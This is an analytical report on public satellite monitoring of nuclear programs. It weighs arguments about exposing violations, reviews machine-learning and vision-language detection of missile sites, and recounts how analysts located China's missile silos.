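*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes two ways in which exposing violations of international rules can weaken those rules, although most theories assume that exposure strengthens them. The violator's neighbors may learn of a danger they had only suspected and arm against it. States further away may learn that violations are common and conclude that breaking the rule would have few consequences for them.

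In Carnegie and Carson's model, a well-informed government that wants to protect a rule hides a violation if publicity will not make the violator stop and others might copy it. Otherwise, it publicizes the violation. Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to compare the model with American decisions about 13 nuclear weapons programs. The United States concealed what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In all five, American officials thought the program would continue whatever they did and feared that others would follow. The other eight decisions also fit the model.

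By 1969, Washington had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection if the weapon's existence became an established fact. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon.

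A more familiar defense of secrecy is that it lets a violator back down without humiliation. Carnegie and Carson make a different argument, since they expect governments to publicize the programs they can stop, and they report mixed evidence on the familiar one. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel an order for German plants that could extract plutonium, in return for American arms and security guarantees, but it pulled out after the deal leaked to the American press. American officials leaked word of South Korea's weapons program to newspapers while applying pressure in private, but South Korea still suspended the program in 1976.

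Either defense is an argument against outside analysts only if governments know about some violations before the public does, silence sometimes does less harm than exposure, and outside analysts can find what governments are hiding. The last condition holds for only some violations. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that the final stages of making a bomb can take place in small laboratories. Producing the material for it usually requires large plants, which are easier to see from above.

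Where the condition holds, the main risk is to arms-race stability, because other states may arm in response. The violator might also speed up its own program. Allison and Herzog think a sudden improvement in detection could lead a state with a hidden program to pause it, roll it back or race openly for a bomb. Crisis stability is at risk when leaders have to respond in public to something they would have preferred to ignore. In *Secret Wars*, described in E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson argues that states conceal even other states' covert activity to keep wars limited. Moric, who favors transparency, accepts that commercial imagery adds to public pressure and leaves less room for face-saving deals.

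Machine learning reduces the work of searching satellite images, so more people can do it. A government might persuade one newspaper to hold a story, but it cannot negotiate with everyone who has access to images and detection software.

Governments do not always use their discretion well. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that the US government is reluctant to publicize violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Carnegie and Carson add that if states know the enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect programs that do not exist and arm against them. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to break that promise when exposure looks dangerous. Outside analysts can make such a promise more credibly because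 they have no treaty to protect.

### Limited transparency and the cost of secrecy

States can design monitoring to reveal less. In the first round of talks on what became the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. American policymakers later realized that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have had access to some of their most sensitive factories. In the second round, they proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. In the example, limiting monitoring in this way keeps the chance of detection high and the value of attacking low. In a book published in 2026, Vaynman shows that adversaries have sometimes chosen lightly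 monitored agreements over intensively verified ones.

No one negotiates what a commercial satellite may photograph. Moric argues that distance already limits what satellites can show, which he calls "a feature and not a bug". In his view, they show enough to rule out the wildest guesses about a rival's forces but leave an attacker unsure of finding everything. This may be true of today's satellites, but the limit depends on current technology and shifts whenever images get sharper or detectors improve.

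The vulnerability argument is weaker when secrecy itself puts a state in danger. Rivals tend to assume the worst about forces they cannot see. The United States did so during the bomber gap of the 1950s, and again in 2002, when its intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman write that this judgment rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, the lack of direct evidence counted for little. Saddam's secrecy helped protect him from coups but also contributed to the invasion that removed him.

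A state whose forces are exposed also has safer options than planning to fire early. Press recommends a mix of hardened and mobile weapons, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once and the owner can risk waiting when a warning is ambiguous. The smaller nuclear powers are the least able to pay for this and have the most to fear from being watched.

The vulnerability argument is much stronger for mobile launchers, which depend on their positions staying secret, than for silos. A silo cannot move, and a rival with spy satellites probably knows where it is, so publishing its location reveals little.

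## The view that governments still decide what matters

Some writers doubt that outside analysts change how states behave, which both supporters and critics of public monitoring assume. They think governments usually know more than the analysts, are the only ones able to act formally on a finding, and influence what analysts look for. If a rival with spy satellites already knows where a silo is, publishing its location does little harm but may also do little good.

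Al-Sayed (2022) makes the most sweeping case in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*. Joseph Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to a disarmament treaty. Al-Sayed, a researcher at Princeton University, argues that some of today's best-known monitoring has strayed far from that purpose, that states have co-opted it to serve "US and Western hegemonic interests", and that it does little to reduce nuclear danger.

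Al-Sayed's master's thesis, *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order* (2024), explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. It draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. In this case, the goal is security and the tool is surveillance. Analysts look for nuclear risks, find some and call for more monitoring, which reveals more risks. Governments promise to manage the risks, and disarmament becomes a lower priority.

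The thesis also draws on Michel Foucault's account of the Panopticon, a prison design in which guards can see every inmate without being seen. Al-Sayed argues that when many observers in a few countries watch the same foreign states, people come to accept the observers' own secrecy as normal and condemn everyone else's. Monitoring then helps entrench an order in which a few states keep nuclear weapons. The thesis interprets existing literature and does not measure how often a published finding changed a policy. Al-Sayed also co-wrote the Princeton workshop report with two others, so these critiques are less independent of one another than they look.

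### What governments already know

Intelligence agencies have sharper satellites than commercial operators, as well as intercepted signals and informants, so Al-Sayed thinks they will probably always keep an edge. Carnegie and Carson's research supports this view, since in five of their cases the United States knew about a nuclear weapons program and kept quiet.

The best-known early success of outside analysts also fits this view. In 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American group, published commercial images of Natanz, where Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant. Witjes and Olbrich (2017) write in *A fragile transparency*, citing research by Sean Aday and Steven Livingston, that the images helped press the Bush administration into admitting that it already knew of an Iranian nuclear program.

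Some findings may even come from a government. Former officials work in many of the outside groups and train younger analysts. Al-Sayed points out that these former officials keep their contacts and may receive hints about where to look. An outside group can then publish what an agency already knew as its own finding.

It is hard to say how many findings this covers. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* credits think tanks with disclosing China's new silos in 2021. The think tanks did inform the public, but American agencies may or may not have found the silos first. Official silence does not settle whether they had, and an agency that knows a site exists may not know what it is for.

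### Who can act on a finding

An outside group can publish the coordinates of a suspicious building but has no right to inspect it. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow left inspections, formal complaints and the final judgment on compliance to the two governments. Only governments, alone or through bodies such as the UN Security Council, can impose sanctions.

According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, courts and investigators in the human rights field are developing standards for open-source evidence, backed by international criminal and humanitarian law. Nuclear analysts have no comparable law under which their data could become evidence, and they mostly publish in the media. One question in the workshop report is whether states could amend the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, to make nuclear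 weapons a crime. In 2009 Mexico proposed a narrower amendment that would have made it a war crime to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, but would not have covered building a silo.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one official body that can use outside findings. After failing to discover secret programs in Iraq and North Korea, it began to assess each state as a whole, using a wider range of information than inspectors collect at declared sites. This information includes commercial satellite images. But the agency decides how to use them, and it needs a state's cooperation to send in inspectors. When the Natanz images were published, it was still seeking the right to inspect the site. Al-Sayed adds that several states, including Russia, have questioned the broader approach because they suspect political bias, a suspicion that is justified in some cases but not in others.

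### Who sells the images and who pays

Witjes and Olbrich looked at how outside groups get their images. In 2014 and 2015 they conducted 13 interviews in the United States, eight of them with analysts outside government and the rest with staff of intelligence agencies, international organizations and imagery companies.

The leading seller at the time was DigitalGlobe, now called Vantor. It earned about 60 percent of its 2014 revenue from government contracts, and some of its employees worked alongside government analysts. The government also depended on DigitalGlobe. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which buys and analyzes imagery for the US government, said of the company, "I can't do my job today without them."

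Satellite images cost roughly $10 to $60 per square kilometer. New images often had a minimum order of 100 square kilometers, which could cost as much as $6,000, so outside groups relied mostly on archived images, for which the minimum was often 25 square kilometers. The archive contained what earlier customers had ordered, and the largest customer was the US government, so its orders affected what everyone else could see. A group that wanted to watch one place regularly usually needed a sponsor or a special arrangement with the company. In return, the company got good publicity from having its name on images of humanitarian crises.

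Some ties to government are more direct. In 2018 the NGA announced a partnership with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to produce unclassified reports on North Korea. *Innovating Verification*, a report on societal verification by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, lists officials from the US State and Energy Departments among its participants. There is less evidence about private funders. Open Nuclear Network's *The Gray Spectrum* describes the network as a program of the One Earth Future Foundation, but this does not show that the foundation steers the research.

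This evidence suggests that customers and funders influence which questions analysts can afford to study, but it doesn't prove that any of them has altered a finding. That influence may have weakened since. Witjes and Olbrich themselves expected competition from Europe, China and elsewhere to lower prices and make groups less dependent. But governments still have some influence. CSIS's *Responding to OSINT* reports that Planet began approving some releases case by case in 2026, after the US government asked it to withhold images of certain areas.

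### Where analysts look and what they expect to find

Witjes and Olbrich found it striking that outside analysts concentrated on places that mattered to American security. One of their examples is a CSIS project that uses commercial images to follow China's construction of artificial islands in the South China Sea. Iran still gets close attention. After the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025, CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran* examined the three main nuclear sites that the United States had struck.

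Saudi Arabia, an American partner, has received less attention. In 2013 an analyst writing for the defense publisher Jane's identified a missile base near the town of Dawadmi. Analysts at the James Martin Center knew about the base, but neither they nor anyone else made it a high priority, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*. The center's analysts checked the site every few years, when new high-resolution images appeared for free on Google Earth.

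Expectations also affect how analysts interpret an image. Christopher Lawrence examined how sharp commercial imagery affected the companies that sell it, outside analysts, journalists and the IAEA. According to Al-Sayed, Lawrence identified a "clandestineness narrative" about the states that analysts watch, in which secrecy looks like guilt and an inconclusive investigation sustains suspicion. Al-Sayed concludes that some of the nuclear secrets analysts uncover were never really secret.

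Ambiguous images could easily fit such a story. A nuclear weapons program needs a known series of plants, including one to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. An analyst who believes that a country has a secret program will expect those buildings to exist, and may mistake a large windowless hall for one of them. The usual method offers only partial protection. Krawec tells new analysts to establish the context before they collect any images. Analysts need that context because a roof means little to someone who knows nothing about the site, but they can also pick up a mistaken assumption while establishing it.

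Good analysts do resist this. In March 2019, soon after a failed summit between President Trump and Kim Jong Un, observers were looking for signs of what North Korea would do next. Images showed vehicles and equipment at a sensitive military site. The specialist website 38 North wrote that their purpose was "unclear", as The World (2019) reported.

Images can also count against an accusation. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center investigated a claim that a site in Iran linked to a company called Matiran housed a secret centrifuge plant. He concluded, largely from information available online, that it did not. Satellite images helped, according to an NTI tutorial. Builders of large underground halls normally dig a huge pit, construct the hall inside it and cover it with earth, as Iran did at Natanz, and work on that scale is hard to hide from satellites. An analyst can therefore test such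 a claim by looking for the pit, whose absence is evidence against it. Lawrence's criticism applies most strongly where no such test exists.

### What public evidence can still do

Even if American agencies knew about every site first, most other governments would not, because they have no spy satellites. Most legislators might not receive secret briefings either. One analyst told Witjes and Olbrich that without public information "it's all left to the privileged decision-makers". The Bush administration learned nothing new from the images of Natanz, but it could no longer avoid discussing what it knew.

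Governments benefit as well. Vantor (2026) promotes its images partly by saying that officials can share them with allies because they are not classified. Vantor has an interest in saying so, but Ulrich and colleagues similarly say that the government can pass analysis like that of the CSIS partnership on North Korea to allies and even to adversaries. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* argues that satellite images also let a wider public check Russia's nuclear threats since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

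Al-Sayed would call much of this co-optation. A government can use outside findings to justify a policy while keeping its own sources secret. This is a serious objection to the idea that outside analysts are independent, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they change little. If their findings help a government win support, the analysts have an effect, though not the one Rotblat hoped for.

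Al-Sayed cites some evidence of such an effect from a survey in which Erik Lin-Greenberg and Theo Milonopoulos asked Americans about an imaginary nuclear crisis. Support for the government's policy fell when outside analysts contradicted its intelligence. Support for using force rose when the analysts revealed something new about a rival. This second result is closer to what critics of public monitoring fear.

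Outside monitors in the United States began largely by tracking American nuclear weapons, which helps answer the charge of selective attention. From 1978 William Arkin, a US Army veteran, pieced together the locations of secret American nuclear sites around the world from obscure reports and congressional testimony. In the early 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, began publishing facts about the American arsenal. Greenpeace identified American ships that carried nuclear weapons into foreign ports. The navy eventually removed the weapons, partly to avoid diplomatic trouble, though the Cold War was also ending.

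Al-Sayed accepts this history and thinks the movement has since turned to foreign secrets. But the Federation of American Scientists took over the council's regular column on nuclear arsenals in 2010 and still writes about the United States. The US government's greater openness may explain some of the imbalance, because analysts have less need of satellite images to find American forces. Openness does not explain the neglect of the Saudi base, which was secret too.

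### Where the three views part

Part of this dispute is about values. Evidence that monitoring makes deterrence more stable will not satisfy someone who thinks its purpose is to abolish nuclear weapons. But the three views also lead to different predictions, which evidence can test.

1. Can machine learning find missile sites without a tip? If analysts still have to be told where to look, governments keep much of their control over what comes to light. If they do not, supporters can expect more cheating to surface, and critics can expect more exposed forces.
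2. What have outside analysts found, and how often have they been wrong? Supporters need a record of reliable discoveries. Skeptics expect to see mostly sites that agencies already knew about, and images that analysts read to fit their suspicions.
3. Can commercial satellites track mobile missiles? The fear that public monitoring weakens retaliatory forces depends heavily on this. If launchers are still hard to follow, the risk to crisis stability is much smaller.
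4. What do governments do after a finding becomes public? Supporters expect explanations and restraint, while critics expect military buildups and less room for compromise. Skeptics expect governments to use the findings that suit them and ignore the rest.
5. Who can cut off the images? A government that can do so in a crisis can remove the public evidence just when supporters most want it and critics most fear it.

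## How well machine learning finds missile sites

Machine learning can already find some missile sites without being told where to look. The best evidence is for surface-to-air missile sites, which defend a country against aircraft and missiles. These sites stay in one place and typically have four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post, a pattern that is easy to recognize from above. But the disagreement among the three views is mostly about other weapons. None of the tests described below involved nuclear missile silos, and the only one involving mobile launchers was limited to places a detector had already marked.

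### Broad area search, step by step

For decades, analysts did broad area search by looking through photographs one after another. Smartt, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Detection via Persistence*, estimated that a skilled analyst may be able to search only 100 to 250 square kilometers a day. At that rate, one person would need between 355 and 886 working days to search the part of southeast China where Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, tried out a detector. Their procedure had six steps:

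1. They cut 88,640 square kilometers of images, at a resolution of 1 m, into windows 256 m wide. Each window started 64 m from the last, so any one spot could appear in as many as 16 of them. This produced 19.7 million windows.
2. The detector gave each window a score for how likely it was to contain a site.
3. They dropped every window that scored below 99 percent, which left 9,278 hits.
4. They grouped neighboring hits into clusters and discarded any hit that stood alone, because a real site should show up in several overlapping windows. This left 2,079 candidates.
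5. They ranked the candidates, putting those with the most and strongest hits first.
6. A person looked at each candidate on a web page and pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it.

The candidates covered about 136 square kilometers, or 0.15 percent of the area.

Marcum and colleagues trained the detector on images of only 94 Chinese missile sites, all outside the search area. For each site, they added images of four nearby places without one. They mirrored, rotated and shifted the images and made black-and-white copies, which turned the 94 pictures of missile sites into almost 900,000. They started with a network already trained to recognize objects in 1.2 million ordinary photographs.

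Nine people then searched for the sites. Open sources listed 14 in the area. Three students with an average of 700 hours' experience with satellite images searched by eye, and all three found the same two additional sites, bringing the total to 16. The other six, four of whom had never analyzed a satellite image, saw only the detector's candidates. The table gives the results, with accuracy measured by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is high only when both are high.

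| Who searched | Average time | Sites found, out of 16 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with some experience, by eye | 60 hours | 12, 14 and 15 | 90.0% |
| Four novices, from the detector's list | 42 minutes | 11, 14, 15 and 15 | 89.9% |
| Two experienced people, from the detector's list | 43 minutes | 15 and 15 | 96.8% |

After a small correction for the area covered, the novices were 81 times faster than the students and about as accurate. They spent little more than a second on each candidate. The speed comparison counts only the time people spent searching. The computers took about 23 hours to prepare and train the detector and another 13 to score the windows.

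The saving in labor is convincing, but whether the search found every site is less certain. The total of 16 assumes that no site went unnoticed, and only three people looked at the places the detector had not marked. Marcum and colleagues also left very wide sites out of their collection, because the network could process only about 250 m at once. The rule about isolated hits eliminated a real site, which the detector had scored at 99.999 percent but in only one window, so anyone working from the list could find at most 15.

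The detector did handle some variation in layout. It marked one of the two additional sites even though that site's launch pads form a semicircle facing Taiwan, a layout that none of the hundred or so other Chinese sites in the collection shares.

Marcum and colleagues also trained a detector on 2,209 sites from around the world. Its average accuracy in testing was 96.4 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for the detector trained on Chinese sites, and they suggest that detectors built for one country may work better. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they tested each detector on its own collection. Chinese sites resemble one another more than sites worldwide do, so the Chinese detector's test was easier.

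### Why rare targets cause so many false alarms

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimate how many errors a detector that is right 99 percent of the time would make in searching 10,000 square kilometers. They assume a resolution of 50 cm and windows 128 pixels wide that overlap by half. Each window is then 64 m wide and starts 32 m from the last, so there is one window for every 1,024 square meters, or about 9.8 million in all. The detector would be wrong on one percent of these, or about 98,000, though Cannaday and colleagues put the number at 88,000. The study area has about two missile sites per 10,000 square kilometers, so either figure means roughly 50,000 errors for every real site.

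The 2017 detector did much better than this, marking only about one window in 2,100. Most empty windows show forest, fields or houses and look nothing like a missile site. Even so, fewer than one in a hundred of its candidates was actually a missile site.

Cannaday and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, searched the same area for the same 16 sites. A newer network reduced the list to 354 candidates. They then used a sharper image of each candidate, at 50 cm resolution, and ran separate detectors for the parts of a missile site: launch pads, missiles, launchers, and groups of launchers. A small neural network combined the results and either kept or rejected the candidate. A round field may look like a missile site at 1 m resolution, but it is unlikely to contain several objects that look like launch pads and launchers.

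| Search | Candidates | Real sites among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 detector | 2,079 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 2020 detector for whole sites | 354 | 16 | 4.5% |
| 2020, with component detectors, keeping every site | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| 2020, with component detectors, best F1 | 26 | 15 | 58% |

The component step cut the number of errors from 338 to 39, or 88 percent, without losing any sites. The version with the best F1 score made only 12 errors, but one was a missed site. Someone checking for treaty violations would probably prefer the version with 39 errors, since all of them are false alarms, which a reviewer can dismiss in seconds.

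These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of detectors and settings, and they report the ones that did best on these 16 sites. A different combination might do best in another region. Sixteen sites is also a small sample, and a detector that misses one site in six on average would still find all 16 about 5 percent of the time.

The two papers give different counts of the 2017 detector's hits before clustering. Cannaday and colleagues give 93,000, but the 2017 paper lists hits for each of ten regions, and these add up to 9,278. The larger number almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point, and Cannaday and colleagues rely on it when they say that their network produced 44 times fewer hits. Their own raw count, 2,079, may also be a copying error, because it is exactly the number of clusters in the 2017 paper. The drop from 2,079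 candidates to 354 does not depend on either raw count.

China is roughly a hundred times larger than the study area. If the 2020 detector marked candidates at the same rate across the country, it would produce about 38,000, which one person working at the novices' pace could review in 13 hours. Searching the country by eye would take more than 6,000 hours, even at the students' pace. False alarms are therefore not a serious obstacle to a national search for targets this large, provided the detector works as well in other landscapes.

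The price of images is a bigger problem. Marcum and colleagues had access to images through DigitalGlobe's foundation, but at mid-2010s prices, buying images of the study area alone would have cost between $0.9 million and $5.3 million.

### Searching from one example or a few words

Both papers use an older approach. Each of their detectors recognizes one kind of object, so an analyst who wanted to find something else would have to collect examples and train another detector. Since 2023, many researchers have instead adapted large general models to satellite images. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing*, count more new datasets pairing satellite images with text in 2025 than in all previous years combined.

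One newer method needs only a single example. A general model turns each patch of an image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar places get similar lists. The analyst clicks on a place of interest, and the software returns the places whose lists are closest to it. It usually treats the lists as arrows and measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) gives short code for such a search. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026) presents a web tool that searches images of the whole world by typed phrase, sample image or location.

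Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lens*, measured how well this works on free images with a resolution of 10 m. Two corrections made the lists more useful. The first removed a component that reflected a patch's position in its image rather than its content. Without this correction, about one patch in twenty had its best match at the same position in another image, far more than chance would explain. The second subtracted the average list for the whole area, so the search compared how places differ from their surroundings. This helped when the target covered less than about 13 percent of the area, as any missile site would.

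Using one processor thread on an Apple computer, the method prepared 1.3 million patches in under three minutes, and a search through them took less than half a second. At that speed, the same thread could prepare the entire study area of Marcum and colleagues in about 12 hours, using images as sharp as theirs. The index would take up about 136 gigabytes, which a small research group could store.

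The search's accuracy is much less impressive. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues tested it on eight types of land cover, but not on missile sites. F1 averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.09 for wetlands to 0.80 for water. In an area of irrigated desert, asking for closer matches shortened the list but left precision at about 45 percent, while recall fell from 55 to 27 percent. The precision and recall figures may be too low, because the reference map broke up the round fields that the search was meant to find. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues could not obtain a map with each field marked individually, and they say researchers need a benchmark of that kind.

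At 10 m resolution, each patch is 160 m wide and a click averages over about 480 m, so a missile site would blend into its surroundings. Sharper images would help, but they cost money.

Embedding search may be most useful as a first step. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues suggest that an analyst could correct the search results and use them to train an ordinary detector. Correcting the results would provide the first hundred labels without a week of work, and Marcum and colleagues needed only 94 labels to train their detector.

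Another method uses a model trained on large numbers of captioned images to match phrases with what they describe. A user can type "round concrete launch pad" and get boxes around likely matches, even if nobody drew boxes around launch pads in the training images. According to *SetOPD* (2026), some newer detectors for satellite images accept text, example pictures or both. Pictures are useful when an analyst knows what a target looks like but cannot easily describe it. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried similar tools for nuclear inspection, using embeddings and typed prompts on the kind of surveillance images that the IAEA reviews.

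### Models that discuss images

An image-language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can describe a picture and answer questions about it. *MilChat* (Köksal and Alatan, 2025) tested several of these models on images of real surface-to-air missile sites, asking for a detailed explanation of each image. A site counted as found if the answer contained a word such as "missile" or "military". OpenAI's GPT-4o found 32 percent of the sites. A far smaller model, which Köksal and Alatan had trained on about 300 images, found 81 percent and wrongly flagged 2 of 100 civilian images.

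The test was deliberately hard, since 188 of its 203 military images were ones that a larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B, had failed to recognize. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Qwen2-VL-72B recognized 101 of 318 military images when asked an open-ended question, but 245 when asked whether the picture showed a military area. Köksal and Alatan made this comparison only on military images, so they could not tell whether the leading question also produced more false alarms.

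Köksal and Alatan report a precision of 98 percent for their small model, but this figure is the share of civilian images that the model left unmarked. In a broad area search, two false alarms per hundred images would mean 20,000 per million. The model looks more useful for checking a short list. If it reviewed the 338 false candidates from Cannaday and colleagues' first stage and made mistakes at the same rate, about seven would remain. The real number would probably be higher, because those candidates resemble missile sites, while Köksal and Alatan took their civilian images from around randomly chosen cities.

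*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much broader test of 19 models on 28 kinds of task, using 9,275 images. The table shows the best score on some of the tasks that matter most for finding weapons. For the two tasks that involve drawing a box, an answer counted as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the correct box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

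| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of land cover | 89% | GPT-4o |
| Name a human-made object or scene, such as a bridge | 73% | GeoRSCLIP |
| Draw a box around the only object of its kind | 70% | InternVL3.5-38B |
| Draw a box around one of several objects, from a description | 63% | GLM-4.6V |
| Identify a specific type, such as an aircraft model | 63% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
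| Count objects | 61% | InternVL3.5-8B |
| Outline what changed between two dates | 13% overlap | InternVL3.5-38B |

No model was best at every task. GPT-4o, which was best at land cover, drew the right box in only 4 percent of cases when it had to choose among several objects. Most models built specially for satellite images did worse than general ones. When Fu and colleagues removed the images and left only the questions, many of the specialized models scored almost as well, so they were often guessing from the wording. The specialized models' weaker results are compatible with the result for Köksal and Alatan's small model, because that model was trained on exactly the task it was tested on.

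All the models in these two tests date from 2025 or earlier, and general models have improved a great deal since, so the scores don't show the limit of what current models can do. Later work suggests, however, that some of the weaknesses remain. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (October 2026) covers foundation models, which are trained on large image archives and then adapted to specific tasks. These match or beat purpose-built models at classifying images and outlining objects, but they struggle to detect changes and to draw boxes at the correct angle. Imtiaz, Nasr Azadani and Alamdari, in *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026), likewise conclude that no single model is best at everything.

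Poor change detection is a particular problem for arms control because analysts often want to know whether something new has appeared. The problem matters less if they can run an ordinary detector on images from two dates and compare what it finds in each.

### Small, rare and disguised targets

At a resolution of 1 m, a surface-to-air missile site may be 250 pixels wide, but a six-meter truck is only six pixels long. Searching for something so small requires sharper images and many more windows, which creates more chances for error. In Cannaday and colleagues' tests, the detector for single launchers wrongly marked 0.6 percent of the images that contained none. They used it only around the 354 candidates. Covering the whole study area with its 32 m windows, each overlapping the next by half, would take about 346 million windows and produce some 2 million false alarms at that rate. Even a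 rate ten times lower would produce about 200,000, and these figures are for launchers parked in the open.

Rare targets are also difficult because there are few examples to learn from. Many countries have surface-to-air missiles, and enthusiasts have mapped thousands of the sites, but some types of nuclear facility exist in only a handful of places. Developers can partly make up for the lack of examples with synthetic images, and have already created synthetic training sets of buildings and aircraft seen from above.

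In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) made pictures of imaginary nuclear power plants. A video-game engine arranged reactors, cooling towers and other buildings in different layouts and varied the time of day, cloud cover, camera angle and number of parked cars. An image generator then used the outlines and depth of each scene to produce a more realistic picture.

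The generated images still had simplified streets, lopsided buildings and inconsistent shadows. When a prompt for an autumn or winter scene had too much weight, the generator sometimes added a background seen from near the ground, because it had learned from few satellite images. Hoster and colleagues made the images to help people practice monitoring an agreement, so they did not test whether a detector can learn from them. They also warn that the images reflect existing ideas of what a nuclear plant looks like. A detector that learned only from such images might miss a plant whose design differs from what analysts expect.

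Disguise works mainly by changing a site's shape or hiding it, and color seems to matter little. When Marcum and colleagues tested their worldwide detectors on black-and-white images, the three larger networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so repainting a site would probably not hide it from such a detector. Köksal and Alatan think their model relies heavily on geometry. Camouflage and dense vegetation cause it to miss sites, while circular fields and industrial plants cause false alarms. A government could exploit this by building decoys or scattering its launch pads, but scattering them would give up the ring layout that lets a site fire in many directions.

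Detectors may also do worse on unfamiliar terrain, and ordinary tests may not reveal this. Researchers often test on a random part of their images, but places near each other look alike, so the test images may be near-copies of the training images. Imtiaz and colleagues warn that this can make accuracy look better than it is. They add that a model trained on images from one sensor may not work on another's if the resolution or wavelengths differ. In 2019, Smartt and colleagues planned to test how well detectors work on new terrain and at new resolutions. Embedding search scores are hard to compare across regions because they depend on the average of the area searched, so a score of 0.45 in one region does not mean the same as 0.45 in another.

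### A test that would settle more

Researchers could run a much better test with existing data. The worldwide collection that Marcum and colleagues assembled includes 357 sites in Egypt, 230 in Russia and 170 in Syria. A team could train a detector without any images from one of these countries, fix all its settings and then run it on the whole country. The team would report how many known sites the detector missed and how many false alarms it raised per 10,000 square kilometers. People would also need to search a random sample of the country by eye, without seeing the detector's results, to estimate how many sites are missing from the collection.

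A detector's recall is hard to establish from a small number of sites. If it finds 16 out of 16, the team can be 95 percent confident only that its recall is above about 83 percent. To show with the same confidence that recall is above 90 percent, the detector would have to find 29 out of 29, and for 95 percent, 59 out of 59. These figures assume that each site is an independent test, but dozens of identical silos in one desert are closer to a single test.

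The test should also include people who try to defeat the detector. They could choose real sites with camouflage nets or unusual layouts, and insert artificial sites and decoys into real images. A detector that finds 95 percent of ordinary sites may find far fewer once the sites' owner knows how it works.

The most informative test for nuclear missiles would be to train a detector only on images taken before 2021 and run it over all of western China, where outside analysts found hundreds of silos that year. The detector would rank possible sites, and researchers would then count how many false alarms a reviewer would have had to check before reaching the silo fields. If the fields ranked near the top, a small group could have found them without being told where to look, but not if tens of thousands of false alarms ranked above them.

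## What outside analysts have found and what they have got wrong

Outside analysts made their best-known discoveries by eye rather than with detectors. They usually started with a clue about what to look for, searched coarse images, and then ordered sharper ones of anything suspicious. They have found hundreds of missile silos this way. Analysts have also mistaken a livestock pen for a nuclear test site.

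### From a television program to the silo fields

The search that led to China's silo fields began with a program on state television's military channel, CCTV-7, which showed launchers for the DF-26, a road-mobile missile, driving along highways and desert roads at an unnamed location. Hans Kristensen matched the scenes to satellite images and placed the launchers near Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, as he explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* (2019). He then scanned the surrounding desert in several image archives and bought sharper pictures from DigitalGlobe. He found more than 100 launch pads, a support base and a landing strip along 90 km of a previously unknown training area.

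Later that year Kristensen spotted what looked like a new type of silo there, after builders removed the roof over it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen In Chinese Nuclear Missile Training*, the opening was 5 to 6 m across, narrower than those of China's older silos. It also lacked the exhaust vents that protect liquid-fueled missiles from the heat of launch. Kristensen inferred that it might be for a solid-fueled missile such as the DF-41, a new ICBM, but he stressed that no government had confirmed it was a silo. The Federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* later counted at least 16 silos under construction. In early 2021, builders covered some of them with inflatable domes like those used over tennis courts in winter.

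The domes protected the work from cold and sandstorms and hid it from satellites, but they were much easier to see than a silo. Each covered about 4,125 square meters, or roughly 460 pixels in an image with 3 m resolution, while a silo opening 6 m wide is only two pixels across.

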